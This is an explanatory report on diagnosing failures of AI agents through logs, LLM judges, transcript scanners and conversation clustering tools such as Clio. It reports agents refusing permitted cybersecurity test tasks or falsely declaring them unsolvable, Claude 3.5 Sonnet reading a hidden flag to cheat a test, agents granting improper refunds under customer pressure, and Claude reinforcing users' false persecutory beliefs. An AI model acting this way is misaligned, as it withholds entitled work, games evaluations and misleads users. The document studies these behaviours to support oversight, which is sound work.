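The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the cases cannot be attributed reliably from such logs. If an agent ignores a date, for example, it may have overlooked the date, or an earlier agent may have left it out of the message.

They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems and kept the complete input to every model call. They also kept what they call metadata, which includes the task, each agent's prompt and tools, and the system's design. Then they removed parts of the record and measured how well a model could still find the error. The model could look up parts of the log as needed and had the correct answer to the task.

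| Record available | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |

This is the most direct evidence that a full-context log helps with diagnosis. Metadata alone added 2 points to step accuracy and inputs alone added 6, but together they added 13, probably because judging whether an agent handled its input properly requires knowing what its job was. Even with the full record, the model missed the exact step in 70% of cases. Without the correct answer, its step accuracy fell to 26%, and a company investigating a complaint may not have the correct answer at first.

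### Do newer models do better?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on part of Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43–52% of the short logs and 25–39% of the long ones, and named the right agent in 57–67% of the short logs and 57–82% of the long ones. This is a large improvement on GPT-4o. However, the percentages fit test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. The best result on long logs would then be 11 out of 28, and differences between the new models mean little. The paper calls their lead over small open models on long logs modest, which seems to understate it, since the best small model in the same comparison found the exact step in only 3 of the 28.

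*DeFA* (2026) reports less progress. The step-by-step method, run with three different models on all 184 logs, found the exact step in 22–27% of cases. In about 60%, its answer was within three steps of the right one. That would save a reader a lot of time in a log of 100 steps, but in a log of nine, three steps on either side can cover seven of the nine.

Newer benchmarks are larger, but what they measure is less clear. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This shows that the inserted error caused the failure, but it can also leave traces that real errors would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped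 right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was almost always right, even though it ignored what the reasoning said.

GPT-4.1, from 2025, found 59% of these errors and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57%, so the newer model did no better. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found at least 99.7%. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without fine-tuning fell by at most 9. A company that trains a judge on inserted errors could therefore get excellent test results but poor diagnoses of real failures.

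In another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-counting classifier each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier found more of the inserted errors (66% to GPT-4.1's 48%), but GPT-4.1 found more of the natural ones (55% to 20%). A company mostly has to diagnose natural failures, so GPT-4.1 would be far more useful to it.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models often contain more information about the faulty step than their output shows. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the exact step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompting method. But the probe learned from labelled failures, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. The probe may have learned such patterns as well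 as signs of the error itself. Also, a company that rents its model usually can't access the activations.

### Why a complete log can leave the cause uncertain

Identifying a decisive error requires judging what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which a log doesn't record. Suppose an agent downloads the wrong file at step 3 and a checking agent approves it at step 9. Correcting either step would have rescued the task. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is at step 3 because the earliest one counts. Chen and colleagues would choose step 9 because the failure could still have been avoided until the checker missed it. The two answers suggest different repairs, even though both are based on the same log.

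People also disagree about which step is faulty. The Who&When annotators were uncertain about 15–30% of their cases, but their guidelines required them to name a single faulty step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked as many faulty steps as they liked in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, for instance, while another accepts an attempt to solve the task with code. The paper concludes that models seemed poor at attribution largely because the benchmarks allowed only one answer. Its own tests let models answer several times and compared their answers with several experts' views. This is fairer when a failure has several causes, but it also gives the models more chances to match one of them.

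How much annotators disagree depends on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in 400 runs from a customer-service test, averaging 29 steps each, and 86 programming runs, averaging 120 steps. Their agreement was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for programming, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The retailer's log is closer to the customer-service runs, and the retailer's written policies would settle many arguments about what the assistant should have done.

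Re-running the task with one step corrected can help, but Chen and colleagues gained only 3 points of step accuracy from it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it rescues the run, but acknowledges that a repair can work without addressing the earliest cause. Outputs also vary between runs, so staff who see 15 of 20 corrected runs succeed need to know whether 6 or 14 of 20 would have succeeded without the correction.

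### Whether wrong attributions cancel out

Someone looking for systematic errors might accept unreliable diagnoses of single cases, hoping the mistakes cancel out over thousands of logs, but that depends on how the mistakes are distributed. In an invented example, the search component caused 70 of 100 failures and the writing component caused the other 30.

| Judge | Right on search faults | Right on writing faults | Right overall | Failures attributed to search | Failures attributed to writing |
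|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 60% | 60% | 60% | 54 | 46 |
| Lopsided errors | 50% | 90% | 62% | 38 | 62 |

The judge with even errors understates the difference but still ranks search first. The judge with lopsided errors is slightly more accurate overall but ranks writing first, so engineers who relied on it would work on the wrong component. More logs would not help, because with 10,000 failures this second judge would still attribute about 3,800 to search and 6,200 to writing.

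Real automated judges do err more in one direction than the other. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared judges that decide whether an agent or a defective test task caused a failure. The weaker judges too often attributed agents' failures to the task. The best set-up, which used GPT-5.2 Codex and let it run code, came close to human agreement.

Accuracy can also depend on when the error happened. For Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, Chen and colleagues found the exact step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. If 60 of 100 failures began early, 20 in the middle and 20 late, the judge would correctly locate about 5 early errors, 4 middle ones and 10 late ones. A team that looked only at these correct diagnoses would conclude that most errors happen late, although only a fifth do.

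Staff can correct for a stable bias if they label a sample by hand. Let b be the share of failures that the judge attributes to search. Let h be the share of real search faults that it attributes to search, and f the share of writing faults that it wrongly attributes to search. The true share of search faults is then

(b − f) / (h − f).

For the lopsided judge, this gives (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.70, which is correct. The correction needs enough hand-labelled cases to estimate h and f, and it can be no more accurate than those labels.

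An accurate labeller can also mislead when the problem is rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers lack evidence, a labeller that mislabels 7% of the answers with evidence and 7% of those without it will flag about 113 answers, more than half of them wrongly.

For early detection, a change in the figures may matter more than their level. If search faults double from 70 to 140 a week and the lopsided judge stays the same, its count of search faults rises from 38 to 73, which staff would notice. But its count of writing faults would also rise, from 62 to 97, so staff would have to read some of the logs themselves before deciding what to repair.

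## Reading the logs of agent tests

Much of the practical experience with reading logs in bulk comes from people who test AI agents. They run the same tasks many times with different models, keep every transcript, and usually have an answer key. They need the transcripts because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a wrong answer key or the absence of a program it needs. Such a fault affects every run of the task.

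### A search for refusals

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps. They come from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several research groups. Their example uses Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, for instance by breaking into a server.

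| Step | In the refusal search |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether low scores reflect what the models can do |
| 2. Prepare a database | Remove empty and incomplete runs, which leaves 1,247 transcripts from 4 models and 15 challenges |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read some low-scoring transcripts, then search for keywords |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals account for failures |
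| 5. Develop a scanner | Have a language model give each transcript one of four labels |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compare its labels with a researcher's |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model |

The scores were lower than the researchers had expected, so they read a small sample of the transcripts. In several, the agent refused to take important steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. To estimate how common this was, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals differently, especially from one generation to the next. A search for "sorry" can also flag an agent that apologises for a typing mistake and carries on.

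They then wrote a scanner that gives a language model a transcript and a rubric, which is a written set of rules for choosing a label. The four labels were no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes meaningful progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). The model had to read the whole transcript because an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

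The researchers tried the scanner on 10 transcripts, then 20. Sometimes the grading model continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they stated more clearly where the transcript ended and what the model's job was. They also recommend asking the model for an explanation before the label and for the numbers of the supporting messages, because LLM judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

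The institute did all this with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool it built with the company Meridian Labs. The tool can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Not every scanner needs a language model. UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* also describes one that looks for calls to unavailable tools, which simple code can do by searching the tool outputs for "command not found".

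### How good the refusal scanner was

Precision is the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds:

precision = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms)
recall = correct alarms / (correct alarms + missed cases)

If 100 transcripts contain a refusal and the scanner flags 110 transcripts, 95 of them correctly, its precision is 86% and its recall is 95%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with 1 as a perfect score.

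Dubois and colleagues report that their scanner told refusals from non-refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 and chose the right one of the four labels in 99.0% of cases. Such high figures are plausible because refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but they do not apply to the final scanner. While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable or the environment was broken. They added such cases to the definition of an indirect refusal, then compared the revised scanner with the same validation set. A fresh set would have been a stricter test, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend using one that played no part in refining the rubric.

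The paper also contradicts itself on two details. It gives the size of the validation set both as 400 transcripts and as a quarter of the database, which would be about 312. It names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The second discrepancy matters more because the paper advises revalidating a scanner after any change of model.

Under the revised definition, the scanner may also label an agent's response a refusal when the agent is right that a task is unsolvable. Researchers will then blame the model for a fault in the test.

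Counting refusals does not show how much they lowered the score. Suppose a model succeeded in 20 of 100 runs and refused in 30. Its success rate is 20% over all runs and 29% over the 70 it attempted, but it may have refused the harder tasks, which would make 29% too high an estimate of its score without refusals. Dubois and colleagues suggest re-running the refused tasks, or testing whether some tasks cause more refusals than others. Such a test should account for repeated runs, because ten refusals of the same task are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

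### When most alarms are false

An accurate scanner, like the labeller for missing evidence, can produce mostly false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose a scanner finds 95% of the transcripts with a certain error and wrongly flags 2% of those without it. The table shows its expected results for 10,000 transcripts.

| Share with the error | Real cases | Cases found | False alarms | Precision |
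|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 140 | 95% |
| 2% | 200 | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

If s is the share of transcripts with the error, r the recall and f the share of sound transcripts that the scanner wrongly flags, then

precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s)).

Validation sets tend to resemble the first row of the table, because researchers deliberately include enough examples of each label. This is a sensible way to measure r and f, but the precision in such a set is a poor guide to the precision for a rare error. To estimate that, staff should put r, f and a realistic estimate of s into the formula.

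A scanner with 9% precision can still be useful, because people then have to read only 219 transcripts instead of 10,000. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" scanners, for instance ones that flag every internet search, and removing false alarms later. Kirgis and colleagues give similar advice for rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database. People can easily check a few alarms, so the main concern should be missing a case.

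Missed cases are much harder to count. Suppose staff read 300 of the 9,781 transcripts that the scanner did not flag and find no errors. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged transcripts is below about 1%. That still allows for up to about 98 missed errors, five times as many as the scanner found. Staff at NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, checked every case of successful cheating they reported, but acknowledge that they may have missed others.

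Using several judges can reduce false alarms. CAISI (2025) averaged scores from three models and reported only the detections above a threshold. If three judges each had the error rates in the table and made mistakes independently, requiring two of them to agree would cut the false alarms in the last row from 200 to about 12. In practice, models often misjudge the same ambiguous passage. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, stress that agreement between judges does not show that their labels are correct. Showing that requires comparing the labels with something like an expert's validated judgement.

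### Faults in half of an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues used LLM judges to examine a test itself, τ-bench Airline, which the company Sierra published in 2024. It has 50 customer-service tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up bookings, make changes and follow a written policy. The test then compares the agent's actions with an answer key.

The usual score is pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. If an agent attempts task i nᵢ times and succeeds cᵢ times, then over T tasks

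pass^5 = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ,5) / C(nᵢ,5),

where C(n,5) again counts the ways to choose 5 runs. With exactly five runs, a task counts only if all five succeed. With ten runs and nine successes, it counts as 126/252, or one half. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task has an expected pass^5 of 33%.

The researchers examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of all runs succeeded, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used these to write a rubric for deciding whether the agent or the test caused a failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs, and the researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks.

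| Fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy inconsistency | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the written policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight; nobody has specified how to pay |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The upgrade tool changes the price but nothing else; the grader rejects correct actions because of a data-type error |

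Many of these were systematic errors in the test. Five of the nine policy inconsistencies were cancellations that the policy did not allow, and three were certificates that customers should not have received. In two other tasks, the database contained the same mistake about a date.

### Whether the agents were twice as good as their scores

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original test understated the agents' capability by about half.

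However, the rise comes almost entirely from the low scores on the excluded tasks. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% on 25 tasks amounts to 10. The 25 excluded tasks therefore account for only 0.4 of a task, an average pass^5 of 1.6%. Removing half of any test roughly doubles the average if agents almost never pass that half, whether the removed tasks are faulty or just difficult.

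The search was also more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, because it began with tasks that nearly all agents failed and the judges' rubric applied only to failed runs. It would probably have missed a task whose answer key accepted a wrong refund, even though excluding that task would have lowered the agents' average.

On the other hand, a faulty task should make nearly every agent fail, and the faults are specific enough for others to check. For example, no agent can properly upgrade a passenger with a tool that only changes the price. A team at Amazon also reviewed the test in 2025 and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this review only after finishing their own, so the two lists support each other.

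There is therefore good evidence that many of the tasks should not count, but weaker evidence that the agents' true score on the full test is 40%. If the agents averaged x% on repaired versions of the 25 tasks, their score on all 50 would be (40 + x)/2. This could be anything from 20% to 70%, and it would be 40% only if the repaired tasks were as easy as the others. Someone would have to repair the tasks and run the agents again to find out.

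### Agents that give in to customers

Kirgis and colleagues also looked for a weakness that pass^5 can miss. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. An LLM judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

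For a company choosing between the two, this could matter more than the headline score, because real customers will soon learn that persistence works. But 13 tasks is a small sample, and the judges' published accuracy figures are for finding faulty tasks, not for detecting persuasion. Under the rubric, a violation also counts as caused by pressure if the agent gave in after the customer pushed, though the agent might have granted the same refund at the first request. Running the tasks again with a customer who asks only once would show how much difference the pressure makes.

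### Repairing a test and running it again

Transluce, a research organisation, made this kind of repair to InterCode, a set of simpler cybersecurity exercises. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool it used, Docent, which searches and summarises transcripts with language models and groups similar findings. GPT-4o had attempted each of 79 tasks five times and succeeded in 68.6% of its runs. Docent grouped the reasons the agent had got stuck, and many involved programs that were not installed. After the researchers changed the set-up, GPT-4o succeeded in 78% of its runs.

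This is better evidence of hidden capability than the τ-bench figure because the researchers reran the agent on the same tasks. The 9.4-percentage-point difference is about three times the variation expected by chance between two sets of runs. Transluce's short announcement attributes the gain to the added programs alone, but the full report also lists network access as a change. At least one task required a download, so the gain cannot be due entirely to the programs.

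GPT-4o still never solved 11 of the tasks. The researchers examined these by hand and found that four were broken. One task was to find the owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed since the answer key was written. The retailer's outdated returns page is the same kind of error.

GPT-4o solved five of the other seven after the researchers gave it a hint or edited one of its steps. Docent stores snapshots of the agent's virtual machine, so a researcher can change a single message and resume the run from that point. These results show how close the agent was to solving the tasks, but they should not count as successes, since the researchers knew what to suggest.

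Log analysis can also lower a score. The same researchers searched Cybench transcripts for unintended shortcuts and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one task by reading the flag in a configuration file that should have been hidden. When they removed the flag from that file, the model failed all ten further attempts.

### Counting before reading

The UK AI Security Institute found one of its most serious problems without an LLM judge. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it had nine models from two unnamed developers attempt each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks ten times. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

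A plot of transcript lengths showed that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, had an unusual length of around 800 messages. In these transcripts, 95% of the agent's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting a flag, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers could no longer conclude much about B4's ability, because it had not engaged with the task in almost a third of its attempts.

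A keyword search confirmed this because B4 kept repeating one phrase. The search on Cybench had failed because the models there varied their wording. Such a search is quick to try, but a low count does not mean refusals are rare. In the institute's study, the search also found the refusal phrase in 10% of transcripts from another model, B5, and a usage-policy warning in 31%. A shorter summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes roughly these two figures to two different agents and does not mention B4's refusals.

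Three other models tended to give up. Between 20% and 60% of their messages on unsolved tasks matched statements of giving up, such as that the task was impossible with the information provided. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check one message against one statement at a time. This was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts, but it would not have worked for Dubois and colleagues, who needed to know whether an agent complied after first refusing. The researchers only spot-checked the results and say statistical validation would have been better.

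### Cost and unreliable judges

These checks cost about £30 per statement for 90 transcripts, or 33 pence per transcript. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100 for one statement and £21,000 for ten. The cost would actually be lower, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their entire token budget. Still, critics can reasonably object that the money might be better spent on more tasks or more runs.

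Kirgis and colleagues reply that judging a run costs little compared with producing it. An agent usually reprocesses its growing transcript at each step. If the transcript grows evenly over 100 steps, the agent processes about 50 times the transcript's final length, while a judge needs to read it only once. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which narrows the gap. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that reading a few logs closely reveals more than additional runs would. That is convincing for InterCode, where more runs would have measured the 68.6% more precisely without revealing that programs were missing. It is less convincing when researchers already trust the test and want to compare two similar models, because that comparison requires more runs.

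People's time is a more serious constraint. Pilditch and colleagues studied one agent's attempt to carry out a research project and write a paper about it. The agent and its helpers generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated. One person would need about 650 hours to read it all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

Critics also object that LLM judges have the same weaknesses as the agents they assess, so someone must check the judge, and then someone must check that check. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their own figures for the τ-bench faults, measured against the manual review, only partly support this reply.

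| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement with the manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 36 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 40 of 50 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% | 41 of 50 |

The judges missed very little but flagged many sound tasks. Without the manual review, relying on GPT-5's list would have removed 12 sound tasks from the test. Counting only the 29 tasks that both judges flagged would have raised precision to no more than 79%, because the two models made many of the same mistakes. But Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the manual review almost as often as the Amazon team did, so part of the disagreement must arise because reasonable people can differ about whether an instruction is too ambiguous. The manual reviewers also started from the judges' list, which may have influenced them.

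Judges are therefore useful for deciding what people should read, but much less useful as a replacement for reading. Pilditch and colleagues add that analysts make many defensible choices, such as which judge model and rubric to use and whether to label messages or whole runs. Someone who tries enough combinations can arrive at almost any finding. In their tool, Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout, analysts define the categories in a file they can reuse for similar tests. Transect stores each judge's answers and links every label to the part of the transcript it describes. Users can also rename a category without changing its definition to check whether the labels stay the same, as they should. These features make an analysis easier to repeat and check, but a wrong rubric will still give wrong labels each time.

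### From tests to deployment

A company can use most of the seven steps on its own logs. Some scanners, such as those for refusals, missing tools and repeated errors, need no answer key. The persuasion rubric also works on these logs because it is used to check the agent's actions against a written policy. The retailer could use it to find customers who talked the assistant into an improper refund. But if a wrong refund occurs in 0.2% of conversations, most alarms will be false, as in the last row of the earlier table.

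The search for faulty tasks is much harder to apply to a retailer's assistant. Kirgis and colleagues could start with tasks that 13 agents had repeatedly failed. The retailer has only one assistant, most customers ask their question once, and nobody marks the answer as a pass or a failure. Staff can group the answers by help page, but they still have to find out which ones were wrong.

LLM judges also have less information in deployment than in tests. CAISI's judges had difficulty inferring from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so staff gave them the result. The judges became much better at spotting unintended solutions when staff also gave them the intended solution. In deployment, nobody has written an intended solution for a new customer's question, and the company's help pages are only a partial substitute because they may be out of date.

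The retailer could get some of the advantages of a test by sending its assistant a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the replies with answers that staff keep up to date. The set would have to include a question about returns, and in September staff would have to change its answer to 60 days. They would also have to check the answers for errors, which test designers find difficult too. In 17 of the 50 airline tasks, the fault lay in the policy, the database or the grading.

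## Finding patterns in conversations that staff do not read

Real users write about their illnesses, employers and families, so their conversations are harder to share than the airline test transcripts, in which the customers are simulated. A large provider also handles millions of messages a day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives only a small number of employees access to such conversations. Its tool Clio has language models read them instead and shows most staff only descriptions of large groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. According to an update to Anthropic's web announcement, also titled *Clio* (2024), the tool has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

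### How a complaint becomes part of a cluster

In the invented example of the outdated returns page, three customers a week complain about a wrong return period. After ten weeks, the retailer has 100,000 conversations, and 30 of them contain this complaint. One customer gives her name and order number and writes that the assistant refused her return after 35 days, although the website allows 60. A system like Clio would process her message as follows. (The minimum of 20 is also invented, as Tamkin and colleagues do not give Anthropic's figure.)

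| Stage | What happens | The customer's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Facets | A small model answers set questions about each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Code adds simple facts, such as the number of messages. | "The user complained that the assistant gave a shorter return period than the website." |
| Embedding | Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. | Her list is close to those of the 29 similar complaints |
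| Clustering | An algorithm groups lists that are close together | The 30 complaints form a cluster |
| Size check | The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts | 30 conversations from 30 accounts, minimum 20: kept |
| Naming | A larger model reads a sample of answers from the cluster, and similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a short description | "Complain about incorrect return periods" |
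| Privacy check | A model grades the description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (entirely general), and the system removes clusters with private information | Grade 5: kept |
| Hierarchy | A model sorts the clusters into broader groups | "Complaints about returns", within "Problems after a purchase" |

The clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres. It assigns each list of numbers to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until little changes. It thereby tries to make the sum

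Σ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the list for conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster. The analyst chooses k. With 1,000 clusters, the retailer's 100,000 conversations would average 100 per cluster, and the 30 complaints might well get their own. With 100 clusters, the average would be 1,000, and the complaints would probably disappear among ordinary questions about returns.

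The wording of the facet question matters just as much. If the retailer asks what the customer wants, the answer for this conversation is to return a sofa, which groups it with every other sofa return. To get a cluster of complaints, the retailer has to ask what the customer is dissatisfied with.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, including $45 for the facets. The UK AI Security Institute's transcript checks cost hundreds of times more per text, though its transcripts were much longer.

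### Tests of accuracy and privacy

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations into its own small clusters, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and at least 92% in every language. On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, it placed 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material.

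This is good evidence that Clio can measure the size of large, familiar topics, but weak evidence that it can find a small, unexpected one, because the topics averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each and the researchers supplied the list of 20. When Clio also generated the broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

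The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and most of the inaccurate ones left out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

For the privacy test, a Claude model graded material from 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After the summary step, the figure was about 1.5%. The model found no such information in the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see. The same grader had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, roughly half of which contained invented private details. However, Claude models also wrote the summaries and descriptions, so the grader could miss the same details the writer missed. Tamkin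 and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated.

### Abuse and misfiring filters

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised employees can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it and read conversations that the company has flagged. The privacy results above therefore do not apply to these runs.

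In one such run, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that somebody was coordinating them, and removed them. They also removed a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these attempts varied enough in format that a simple text search would have missed them. Anthropic does not automatically ban the accounts in a cluster, because some of them may be innocent.

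Clio also helped staff find systematic errors in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the programs that flag conversations for possible rule violations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose together (correlation 0.71), and staff could look for classifier mistakes in the clusters where they disagreed.

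| Ratings and flags | Likely mistake | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern, many flags | False alarms | Advice on CVs; programming questions related to security; combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons |
| High concern, few flags | Missed violations | Translations of sexually explicit texts; role-play "with sensitive themes", of which the classifiers flagged 31% |

This method searches for slices without anyone having to name them beforehand. A quality team is unlikely to have thought of Dungeons & Dragons as a property to test. However, a disagreement between the rating and the classifier shows only that one of them is wrong. The researchers treated the ratings as correct for this purpose because they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations. The game statistics are an obvious false alarm. The 31% is harder to interpret, since some of the other 69% may have been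 harmless.

### A harmful pattern that users rated highly

Several AI providers have since built comparable systems, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), and researchers have used such tools to study education, the economy and health. One of the largest studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. The paper calls this disempowerment potential, rather than disempowerment, because a single conversation seldom reveals what the user really values or what they do afterwards.

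A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. The researchers then clustered descriptions of the moderate and severe cases to see what happened in them. In one cluster, Claude had repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

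Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The validation leaves room for doubt about severe cases, the rarest category. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Because severe cases are rare, wrongly rating 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The difference between subjects is more reliable because it is much larger, although emotional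 conversations may also be harder to rate.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps longer. In this sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had appeared shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Rates increased even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed cannot explain the whole rise. A sample of unrated conversations from the whole year would have removed the change in raters as a possible explanation, but by then Anthropic had no such sample.

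Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average. Ratings were also higher where users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, but lower where they regretted a message or decision. A company that relies on bad ratings to find problems would therefore notice the cases of regret but could mistake the cases of false belief for good service.

### Categories that nobody can check

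In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. They received only clusters and counts. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks that had real consequences for others or were hard to undo. That figure depends on how Claude interpreted the question, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check.

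The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all of Oxford's results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused misleading descriptions.

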